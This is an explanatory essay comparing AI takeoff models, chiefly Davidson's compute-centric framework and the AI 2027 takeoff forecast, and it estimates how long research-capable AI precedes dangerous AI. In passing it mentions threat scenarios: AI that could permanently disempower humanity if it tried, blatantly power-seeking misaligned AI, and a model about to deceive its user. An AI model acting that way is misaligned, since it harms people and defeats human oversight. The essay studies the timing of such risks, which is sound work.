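# Takeoff-model estimates of the time between research-capable and dangerous AI

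## What interval do takeoff models estimate, and how?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding humans. Takeoff models are attempts to estimate the length of that period, in months or years, from assumptions about computing power, research labour and the difficulty of further progress. The subject is no longer niche. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, consider the possibility that automated research would set off runaway progress.

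If AI will do much of the work of understanding AI, it matters how much calendar time passes between its becoming able to do that work and its becoming dangerous. Takeoff models bear on the length of this interval. Tom Davidson argues in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) that safety work is probably most useful on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous themselves, and that a faster takeoff leaves less time for it.

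This work is largely interpretability, which is research that explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. For instance, a researcher might claim that a certain pattern of activity inside a language model appears whenever the model is about to deceive its user. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the technical supplement to the widely read scenario AI 2027, lists interpretability among the fields that a large automated workforce could pursue quickly, because it does not need costly experiments.

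An interpretability finding is of little use until someone has validated it, which means testing whether it is true and reliable enough to base a safety decision on. The tests cover whether changing the pattern changes the behaviour, whether the finding holds for prompts and models that the researcher had not looked at, and how often it raises a false alarm. If findings come faster than people can validate them, the length of the interval between research-capable and dangerous AI matters a good deal.

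Earlier writers argued over whether takeoff would be "fast" or "slow". According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump with little warning, while Paul Christiano expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. These labels no longer fit well. Davidson's model belongs to the gradual school, but Astral Codex Ten points out that it still has AI going from a fifth of human jobs to all of them in about three years. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that by November 2026 Christiano himself expected very rapid progress very soon.

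### Effective compute and uplift

Most of the models place AI systems on a single scale, effective compute: the computation that goes into training a system, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Davidson writes it as a product of three terms:

effective compute = dollars spent on training × computations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

He measures computing in units of one computation at 2020 efficiency. If today's algorithms need half as many computations as 2020 algorithms to produce the same system, efficiency is 2 and each computation counts as two units.

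AI progress depends on hardware, which includes spending and computations per dollar, and on software, which includes algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland also count training data as software. Work on short takeoffs focuses mostly on software because a company can apply a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip must first be manufactured. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves algorithms and data, without more chips.

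*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI already performs. Tasks that AI still cannot do eventually limit what gains in efficiency alone can achieve. A single figure for effective compute does not separate the two kinds of gain, so two systems with the same figure might differ greatly in how useful they are to a research group.

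Uplift is how many times faster work goes with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland call it the "progress multiplier." By their definition, a company with an uplift of 5 makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, not counting gains from more computing power. Uplift also depends on the kind of work. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster than people does not make research a hundred times faster, since somebody still has to choose the experiments and wait for the results.

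Thomas Kwa's METR note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a formula for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work, when the remaining human tasks limit the pace. If AI does a fraction f of the work in negligible time, uplift is 1/(1 − f). Automating half the work doubles the pace, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. Kwa guessed that f for AI research was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which implies an uplift of 1.33 to 2. Later that year METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate and METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate covers AI progress as a whole, so it is not directly comparable with a figure for coding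 or software research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think bottleneck arguments of this kind prove less than they seem to, because an AI that picked much more valuable experiments could more than double the pace of research even if the experiments took as long as ever to carry out. Research taste is the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from their results. Much of the later disagreement about takeoff concerns how far AI can improve at this skill.

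### The milestones

Takeoff models need defined milestones to measure the time between. The superhuman coder milestone comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. The other definitions below follow that forecast's successor, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasting group.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | On 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and on average each does the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder |
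| Automated Coder (AC) | On 5% of the project's compute, the AI does all the coding by itself, as fast as the present human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The AI automates AI research fully: it qualifies as an AC, and its research taste equals that of a staff in which every researcher is as skilled as the best one |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | The AI exceeds the project's best researcher by twice the margin by which that researcher exceeds the median one |
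| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | At virtually all cognitive tasks, the AI exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional |

SC and AC are easy to confuse because both concern coding alone and both leave the choice of experiments to people. But an AC only has to replace the coders the project already has, while an SC has to supply a far larger and faster workforce in which every member is as good as the company's best coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes AC as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AC is the less demanding milestone, so it should come no later than SC. A takeoff that starts from AC is therefore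 somewhat longer than one that starts from SC, even if two forecasters agree about everything else.

The definition of SAR has also changed. The 2025 forecast set the same requirement for SAR of 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers, but the AI Futures Model drops it. Lifland and colleagues now describe SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

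AI Futures Project measures the margins in the definitions of SIAR and ASI in standard deviations. It imagines drawing endlessly more researchers from whatever process produced the human ones, finds the percentile at which the AI would fall among them, and converts that percentile into a distance from the median. If the best human researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, a SIAR is 9 above it. No human researcher is that far above the median, so the definition extrapolates human differences well beyond the observed range.

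TED-AI is defined more concretely, as an AI that could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI-relevant compute. Unlike SAR and SIAR, which measure skill at AI research, TED-AI and ASI measure skill at cognitive work in general. AI Futures Project calls its translation from research skill to general skill very rough. An AI might well reach TED-AI before SIAR.

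Davidson's main measure is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He uses these thresholds instead of research milestones and acknowledges that such start and end points are "pretty arbitrary".

None of the models has "can do interpretability research" or "is dangerous" as a milestone. Davidson considers a measure related to the second, the time from misaligned AI that blatantly seeks power to AI that would cause an existential catastrophe if misaligned, but says his framework offers no straightforward way to predict it. One first has to translate those capabilities into something the model calculates, such as the share of tasks automated, which requires judgement about more than capability. Davidson notes that AI that multiplied cognitive output tenfold without making plans or understanding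 who holds power might be much less risky than AI that did both. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the field also has no common yardstick for AI research automation. Every estimate of the interval therefore depends on which milestones one treats as "able to do research" and "dangerous", and that choice can change the answer as much as the choice of model does. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous at SAR expects a far shorter interval than someone who thinks it does so at ASI.

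### The shared recipe

The models use much the same method. The modeller chooses a start and a finish, then estimates the distance between them, how fast AI will progress, and how that speed will change along the way. The modeller then simulates progress from start to finish.

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the distance between capability milestones in years of human-only work. For example, they ask how long researchers with a fixed staff and fixed hardware would take to build a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) if they had a superhuman coder (SC) but were not allowed to use it to speed up their research. If the answer is four years and AI speeds the work up by a constant factor of 8, building the SAR takes six months.

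In practice the speed-up would grow as the AI improved, so the time taken would also depend on how it grew. If the speed-up starts at 2 and rises smoothly to 8, gaining the same percentage with every human-year of work completed, the four human-years of work take about 13 months. If it starts at 8 and rises to 32, they take a little over three months. Most disputes about takeoff are about how far apart the milestones are, how fast progress goes at the start, or whether it then speeds up or slows down.

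Distance can be measured just as well in other units, such as effective compute, which Davidson uses. In his example, AI that automates all cognitive tasks needs a million times as much effective compute as some weaker AI. Effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 110% a year, the sum of 30% for spending, 40% for computations per dollar and 40% for algorithmic efficiency, so a millionfold increase takes about 13 years. In his full model, AI can raise those growth rates.

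Once AI feeds back into research, distance and speed are no longer separate inputs. Kwa's note, a simplification of the AI Futures Model that gets by with 8 parameters in place of 33, shows the loop in two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ( v × (log(C × S) − log E) )

S is software efficiency, C is computing power, L is human research labour, and C × S is effective compute. The fraction of research tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve, σ. The curve passes one half when effective compute reaches E, and v sets its steepness. Better software raises effective compute, which raises f. Human researchers can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, so software improves even faster. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute speed up software progress, and the larger β is, the harder each further gain in efficiency becomes. METR presents this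 as a model of when automation arrives, not of takeoff, because it leaves out the later effect of superhuman research taste, which the AI Futures Model includes.

The models also differ in what they allow to grow, so their forecasts are not quite comparable. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold training compute fixed. The AI Futures Model lets the project's compute increase but leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips. Davidson (2023) includes hardware research and rising investment, while Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, focus on software after AI has fully automated the research.

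### Why the answers are distributions

Nobody knows the right value for any of these inputs, so the modeller gives each one a range of plausible values and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value from each range, runs the model and records the result, repeating the process thousands of times if necessary. The output is a spread of possible lengths for the interval, and half of the runs give a length below the median.

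The spread of a model's results is only as reliable as its input ranges. AI Futures Project states that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give a similar warning about their forecast. A 10% chance of a very short takeoff therefore reflects the forecasters' uncertainty, unlike a 10% failure rate in an engineering test, which is measured.

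The distributions are also skewed, because a stage cannot take less than zero time but could take decades if progress stalls. The most likely value is therefore below the median. This has caused confusion, and Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later.

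When stage lengths are skewed toward long delays, the median total can be longer than the sum of the stage medians. The three stages of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast have medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, which add up to about nine months, but their median for the whole period from SC to ASI is about 13 months. If two independent stages each have a 60% chance of lasting one month and a 40% chance of lasting two years, each has a median of one month. But the chance that both are short is only 36%, so at least one is usually long, and the median total is 25 months. More stages mean more chances for a long delay. The effect is weaker if the stages tend to be fast or slow together, as they may well be when the same research difficulties affect all of them.

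Unlike medians, averages can be added across stages, but they are little help when a stage has a real chance of lasting more than a century, as the last stage of that forecast does. Estimating the interval under a different view of "research-capable" or "dangerous" therefore requires running the simulation between the new start and finish, rather than adding or subtracting published medians.

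## How long does the compute-centric model give?

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates that AI would take about three years to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to readily automating all of them. He wrote the report for the grant-making foundation then called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, programmed the report's simulation, which Davidson calls the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a public version with adjustable inputs.

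AI can "readily" perform a task if using it would be profitable and organisations that prioritised the change could adapt their workflows within a year. It can readily automate the task if there is also enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who now does it. Neither definition requires anyone to have adopted the AI. The *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. Physical jobs count in part because they involve some thinking; a plumber, for example, has to work out what is wrong with the pipes.

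Davidson chose 20% as the starting point because a single success, such as self-driving cars, might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He thinks AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. He believes that by the end point, when AI can replace all human cognitive work, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it tried. If he is right, AI becomes dangerous by the end of the three years, and possibly well before.

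### The size of the gap

Davidson's best guess is that training an AI to perform all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to perform 20% of them. He considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times as much plausible.

The evidence for the size of the compute gap between 20% and full automation is thin, as Davidson acknowledges. He assumes that full automation would take about 10^36 computations with 2020 algorithms, and he doubts that 10^27, some 300 times the largest training run of the time, would be enough for 20%. The gap should then be less than nine orders of magnitude. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average, and extrapolating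 ("heroically", he says) to a brain ten times the size gives a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude.

A reviewer of the draft objected to this step in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer argued that the gap should run from the economically useful task that is easiest for AI to the one that is hardest, and that evidence from a single field is a poor guide to its size. AI passed the whole human range in Go while it could barely do other work. The reviewer also thought that most of Davidson's figures were lower bounds, and that he should use the largest lower bound rather than something like their average. Some language tasks seem to need about four orders of magnitude more compute than others, and tasks that AI has to learn by trial and error may need another four, so the full gap could exceed eight. Davidson partly agrees in his published summary, where he expects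 real jobs to vary more than language benchmarks do, but his best guess is still four orders of magnitude. The objection seems strong, and if it is right, takeoff on this model is slower than he estimates.

### How investment closes the gap

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, computations per dollar and spending. Davidson takes the first two from a semi-endogenous growth model. In such a model, technology improves because people invest in research, but each further improvement is harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing if progress is to continue at a steady rate. For software he has, in effect:

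S = k × R^r, and therefore g(S) = r × g(R)

S is software efficiency, R is all the money spent on software research so far, g stands for the growth rate of each, k is a constant, and r is the number of doublings of efficiency that each doubling of R produces. Suppose annual spending stays flat. Then R grows by the same amount each year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage, and progress slows down. From historical data Davidson estimates r at about 1.25 for software and about 5 for hardware. (In Kwa's equation for software progress, β plays the part of 1/r, so an r of 1.25 corresponds to a β of 0.8.)

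He then estimates how fast spending will grow, assuming that investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, cumulative spending on software research grows by about 25% a year, which makes software efficiency grow by 1.25 × 25%, or about 31%, a year and double every 2.2 years. Annual spending on hardware research grows by 17% a year, but cumulative spending takes years to reach that growth rate, so computations per dollar at first double only about every three years. World spending on AI chips also doubles every three years.

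Companies can also devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to the largest training run. In Davidson's model, this share rises about threefold a year until it reaches a ceiling. This increase can happen only once, but it is quick and covers about one order of magnitude of the four-order gap. The other sources of growth together cover about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so the remaining three take about eight years. Halving the gap to two orders of magnitude would shorten takeoff by well over half, to only two or three years.

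Davidson finds that only the compute needed for full automation affects the result more than the gap does. If full automation takes little compute, there is less room for a wide gap below it. For a fixed full-automation requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but full automation earlier, because weaker AI starts helping with research sooner.

That last result is less secure than it looks. The simulation computes the difficulty of every lower level of automation from the requirement for full automation and the gap. If we learned that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than we thought, but learned nothing new about the 20% mark, the formula would make the 5% mark about twelve times easier to reach, and investors would wake up years earlier. But learning that the hardest tasks are harder is no good reason to think the easiest ones are easier. Whatever makes the gap wide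 in reality, such as a shortage of good training data, might also discourage investment, and changing only the gap in the simulation would miss that effect.

### What partial automation adds

The figure of eight years ignores any help from AI. To include it, Davidson uses a standard tool from the economics of automation, a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation has three of these, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. A stripped-down version with only human and AI labour shows how they work:

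Y = [f × a^ρ + (1 − f) × h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, f is the fraction of tasks that AI has taken over, a is the amount of AI work on each of those tasks, and h is the amount of human work on each of the others. The parameter ρ sets how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others. When ρ is negative, the tasks with the least work limit total output.

Say there is one unit of human labour. When AI takes over a fraction f, people crowd into the remaining tasks and h rises to 1/(1 − f). If AI merely matches the human effort per task, Y is also 1/(1 − f), which is the formula for uplift in Kwa's note. If AI work is unlimited, a^ρ goes to zero for negative ρ, and what is left is:

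Y = 1/(1 − f)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks then multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64. So he expects more uplift from partial automation than Kwa's formula gives, provided that developers run a great many copies. The full version also includes tasks that neither people nor AI can do without equipment. In software research, that equipment is the computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it can limit progress no matter how many AI researchers there are.

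With Davidson's best guesses for everything else, help from AI cuts the time the simulation takes to cross the gap from about 12 years to about five. The 12-year figure reflects some bottlenecks that the simpler calculation left out.

### From five years to three

The well-known figure of three years comes from a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 runs. Davidson and Epoch AI drew each input from a range between a conservative and an aggressive value, with Davidson's best guess in the middle, and let related inputs vary together. They replaced any draw that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Doing so lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median takeoff from five years to about four. The median takeoff fell by about another year when they allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

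The table gives the number of years from 20% to 100% automation, first for tasks in the whole economy and then for tasks in software and hardware research. The simulated figures cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100.

| Percentile | Simulation: economy / AI research | Lower training requirements: economy / AI research | Davidson's own view: economy / AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 / 1.6 | 0.5 / 1.7 | 0.3 / 1 |
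| 20% | 1.2 / 2.2 | 0.7 / 2.2 | 0.8 / 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 / 4.3 | 1.7 / 3.7 | 3 / 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 / 9.6 | 3.9 / 6.4 | 10 / 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 / 14.6 | 6.1 / 9.1 | 20 / 25 |

Davidson's own distribution is wider than the simulated one in both directions. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, which the simulation cannot represent. He also generally lengthens takeoff by about 30% to account for delays in deploying AI, reassigning researchers and gathering data. The simulation leaves out deployment delays. Davidson partly allows for them by using a smaller gap, but the reviewer doubted that this always works. In runs where growth becomes explosive, the lag between inventing an improvement and using it has to shrink towards zero, and Davidson would need to argue that it does.

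Some accounts of the report give 3.5 years instead of three. They probably rely on the interactive site, where the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median date of 2045 for full automation. The summary gives 2.9 years and 2043. The figures presumably come from different runs, and the range is wide enough that the choice between them matters little.

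### The interval for research

The research figures in the table are more useful than the headline figure for estimating how long research-capable AI would exist before dangerous AI. The median time from automating 20% of AI research tasks to automating all of them is 4.3 years in the simulation and five years in Davidson's own estimate. This is longer than the figure for the whole economy because research is probably easier to automate, so AI reaches the 20% mark in research earlier, when progress is still slow. By the time AI can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, it may already do most AI research, and progress is fast.

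The interval may have started already. Kwa guesses that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research in January 2026, which would put it past the 20% mark. If AI reached that mark by then, an interval of 4.3 years would end by the spring of 2030. This date is only a rough guide, because Kwa and Davidson don't measure the share of tasks in quite the same way.

Progress also accelerates over these years. Five years before full automation, software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years in the median run. Two years before, it doubles every 1.2 years, and one year before, every 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Most of the interval would therefore look much like ordinary progress, with AI that is only somewhat useful for research. AI that could do most of a safety researcher's work would arrive near the end, when little time is left to use it.

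Davidson separately estimates that going from AI that matches human professionals at all cognitive tasks to AI that far exceeds them would probably take less than a year, unless developers chose to slow down. He argues that human researchers already double software efficiency about once a year and that the new AI would multiply research effort more than tenfold, so the next doubling might take a month or less. His simulation uses a more cautious 2.5 years as the recent doubling time for the relevant algorithms, so a tenfold increase in effort gives a first doubling in three months. Several doublings would still fit into a year if they did not become much harder. The software-feedback models examine whether they would.

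He lists other things that might slow this step, including costly experiments and training runs that last months. Another is that if full automation needs very little compute, below about 10^28 computations, developers might not have enough compute to run the large number of AI researchers his argument relies on. In that case, research-capable AI could arrive early, but the final step could be slower.

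None of these figures measures AI's actual effect on the economy. Because companies take time to adopt AI, Davidson expects the time from AI that adds $10 trillion a year in practice to AI that could kill us to be many years shorter than the simulation implies. The dangerous AI might even come first. If people wait for economic evidence before starting safety research, the whole interval could be over before they begin.

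### What newer growth rates imply

The run with a 10,000-fold gap took five years, which is about sixfold a year. The median time of three years goes with a median gap of about 2,000-fold, or roughly 14-fold a year. People sometimes compare current progress with a rate of about 21-fold a year, but that figure mixes the two results by combining the 10,000-fold gap with the three-year median.

Current growth may already be as fast as that. Recent estimates have the compute in the largest training runs growing about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about three- to sixfold, though the second range is very uncertain. Multiplied together, they give 15-fold to 30-fold a year. The following is simple arithmetic, with no acceleration from AI:

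| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to cross 10,000-fold | Time to cross 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold (5 × 3) | 3.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 30-fold (5 × 6) | 2.7 years | 2.2 years |

Current growth rates alone would cross the gap in about the time Davidson's median run takes with automation included. The largest difference is in the software term. He assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, or improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, and described this as conservative at the time.

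If automation shortened these times by a factor of 2.5, as it does in his simulation, crossing the 10,000-fold gap would take between 1.1 and 1.4 years. That is probably too short. Present growth already includes some help from AI, so part of the speed-up would be counted twice. Spending also can't grow at this rate for long, because it would soon take up an implausible share of the economy. If compute growth fell to twofold a year and algorithms improved threefold, crossing the gap would take about five years without further help from AI.

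It is also doubtful that the two rates can be multiplied. The reviewer cited a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM, in which the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. If that trend is extrapolated from 10^24 to 10^36 computations, a fixed multiplier would understate the advantage by a factor of about 150. The reviewer also thought that a new technique might take AI to full automation within the decade without showing up in measures of efficiency. An example of such a technique is chain of thought, in which a language model works through a problem in writing before it answers. A technique like this would make takeoff faster than Davidson predicts, while a wider gap would make it slower, and the reviewer took both possibilities seriously.

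Newer inputs bring full automation forward and shorten the takeoff. When Davidson lowered the median requirement for full automation from about 10^36 to about 10^31 computations, the median date moved from 2043 to late 2033, and the median takeoff in the economy fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. The median takeoff for research tasks fell less, from 4.3 years to 3.7. He estimated separately that faster software progress would bring full automation forward by two to five years. The two shifts can't simply be added, because each leaves less time for the other to have an effect. As the reviewer had urged, he also allowed for AI that makes up for a smaller training run by thinking longer about each problem, which brought his best-guess date forward by about five years.

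A proper update would need to revise both the growth rates and the rule that threw out runs with more than 5% of AI research already automated. That rule reflects a judgement from early 2023. On Kwa's numbers, the automated share is now above 5%, so the rule would throw out runs that match the present. The reviewer had asked for a test against history, such as starting the simulation in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade, and compared the exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750. On software, at least, the years since early 2023 suggest that Davidson's central assumption was too slow.

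### GATE and the wider economy

Davidson calls his assumptions about investment "hacky". In his model, spending rises at set rates once AI passes the 6% mark, whatever investors stand to gain. Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), instead derives investment from its expected benefits. An imaginary planner divides world output between consumption and investment in chips, hardware and software research, and other capital. The planner's goal is to maximize the total value of consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. Investment produces effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

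*GATE* also makes it more expensive to build chip factories or other capital very quickly, which should lengthen takeoff compared with a model in which spending can surge freely. The planner foresees that AI will be valuable and invests early, which would bring the 20% mark forward and might leave less room for a surge in spending afterwards. Users can weaken this effect by making the planner unsure how much compute automation needs, or by having it undervalue research whose benefits go partly to others. They can also choose whether displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce. In Davidson's model, they move to the remaining tasks immediately.

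*GATE* is hard to use for estimating an interval for research. Epoch AI built it so that users could enter their own assumptions and see the effects on automation and growth, so any date it produces depends heavily on those assumptions. The main feedback loop its designers describe also runs through the economy, as automation raises output and some of that output is reinvested in AI. An AI company that uses its own systems to do research benefits more directly, perhaps long before world output rises. Davidson's model includes this loop, but as one part of a larger economy. *GATE* also leaves out the supply of training data and, like Davidson's model, reduces all algorithmic progress to a single number.

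Neither model was meant mainly for the period after AI has fully automated research. Davidson focused on the approach to human-level AI because he thought a fast takeoff was most likely to begin there. His figure of less than a year for the next step is a judgement supported by the simulation, and he gives no probability distribution for it. The AI 2027 forecast starts much closer to human-level AI and divides the remaining time into stages.

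## How long does AI 2027 give, and where do its months come from?

AI 2027's takeoff forecast gives about a year from a superhuman coder (SC) to superintelligence (ASI), while its scenario gives nine months. The scenario, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, take over its research. The takeoff forecast, a separate document by Kokotajlo and Lifland, estimates how long each step would take once an SC exists. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when the SC will arrive.

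Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the SC arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story. A reader can therefore reject that date and still accept a takeoff of about a year, though the two questions are not quite independent. They argue that most obstacles to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 would also delay the SC, so assuming such an early SC makes some of those obstacles less likely. If the SC comes later, the gap after it might be different.

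| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Forecast median (80% range) | Uplift on all AI software research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 |
| SAR | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
| ASI | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

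The scenario's dates differ from the forecasters' medians because the forecasters kept adjusting their estimates after settling the plot, but they consider the scenario's dates nearly as plausible. The inputs are closer to Kokotajlo's views than to Lifland's because the two did not have time to estimate each input independently.

### Rebuilding the months

In the forecast, uplift rises exponentially from one milestone to the next. This could mean that it grows by the same percentage each month or with each human-year of work completed. The companion timelines model's code calculates uplift from the share of work completed, and the same rule reproduces the published takeoff figures well.

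Suppose that a step takes H human-years and that uplift rises from a to b. After a fraction x of the work, uplift is a × (b/a)^x. Dividing each small piece of work by the uplift at that point, and adding up the pieces, gives the calendar time:

T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For SC to SAR, this is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or 0.40 years.

| Step | Human-only time (80% range) | Uplift | Time by hand | Published median |
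|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of zero; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

So 118 years of human work fit into about ten months. The hand calculation gives a slightly long time for SC to SAR because it leaves out the 15% chance that the step takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median work from 4 years to about 3.4, and the formula then gives 0.34 years. It also gives the published 90th percentile of 0.95 years. The published median for the whole takeoff is longer than ten months because the stages have skewed distributions, which makes the median of their total larger than the sum of their medians.

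Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% range of 0.04 to 56 years for the step from SAR to SIAR, but the 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6. The formula turns 380 human-years into about 5.9 calendar years, and a 10% chance of spending 56 years or more on this step alone would be incompatible with their 90th-percentile date of 2034 for the SIAR.

The total time depends a good deal on how uplift rises between milestones. If uplift gained the same amount, rather than the same percentage, with each human-year of work, the three steps would take about seven and a half months. If it stayed at its starting level until the next milestone, they would take almost two years. Under the published rule, work speeds up between milestones, so the first of the four human-years between SC and SAR takes two months and the last takes two and a half weeks.

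Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected a slower takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. Their combined median for SC to SAR was 0.55 years, with a range of zero to 2.1 years. Three of them also estimated SAR to SIAR, and their combined median was one year, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. Yet they thought this step would take humans only 11.5 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. Dividing human time by calendar time suggests an average uplift of roughly 12 for the FutureSearch forecasters and about 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The two groups seem to disagree more about how much AI would speed up the work than about how much work there is.

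### How much work separates the milestones

An SC can carry out experiments but may be poor at choosing them. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four possibilities for what it would lack:

| What separates the SC from an SAR | Probability | Human-only time (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | None |
| New training tasks that need no more compute than the SC's did | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
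| New training tasks that need much more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The new training tasks might include predicting the result of an experiment or managing a team of SCs. Such tasks can be hard to grade, because there is no quick way to test whether research was worth doing, as there is to test whether code works.

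The estimates in this table are mostly guesses. For the scientific advance, Kokotajlo and Lifland cite game-playing AI, which they say took about a decade to get from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, which learns from much less data. The two systems date from 2016 and 2021, so it actually took about five years. One success in games is weak evidence about research taste, and a field that was stuck for 15 years would have suggested a longer estimate.

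AI 2027 identifies no specific obstacles between SAR and SIAR, so it extrapolates from differences between people. It guesses that building an AI as good as the median researcher takes a total of ten years of research at the 2025 rate, and that reaching an SAR takes five more. The step from the median researcher to the best therefore multiplies cumulative research by 1.5. By definition, the SIAR is two more steps of that size beyond the SAR, so reaching it multiplies cumulative research by 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34. The difference is the 19 years in the forecast.

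AI 2027 then guesses that the gap from SIAR to ASI is 1.5 times the gap from SAR to SIAR. Roughly 1 of that 1.5 is for outdoing the best people in the whole field instead of in one company, and the other 0.5 is for extending the AI's skill to every other kind of cognitive work. With the central inputs, this comes to about 80 human-years. The simulation, which draws inputs from wide ranges, gives a median of 95.

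These figures depend heavily on the guess of five years from median researcher to SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland also work through an example with ten years, in which SAR to SIAR takes 60 human-years. Applying their method to the last step, SIAR to ASI, gives 560 human-years. With uplift unchanged, the time from SAR to ASI rises from five and a half months to nearly two years. The evidence available in 2025 probably could not have distinguished five years from ten.

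Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that they account for diminishing returns to research only by intuition in the step from SC to SAR. In the later steps they hold returns constant, although they expect them to fall as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. They think this matters little over short periods, but 95 human-years is a lot of research, even if AI does it in two months.

### Where the speed-ups come from

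Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster but research only about 5 times faster. They base the second figure on a list of ways that faster coding could help researchers get more out of the same computing power.

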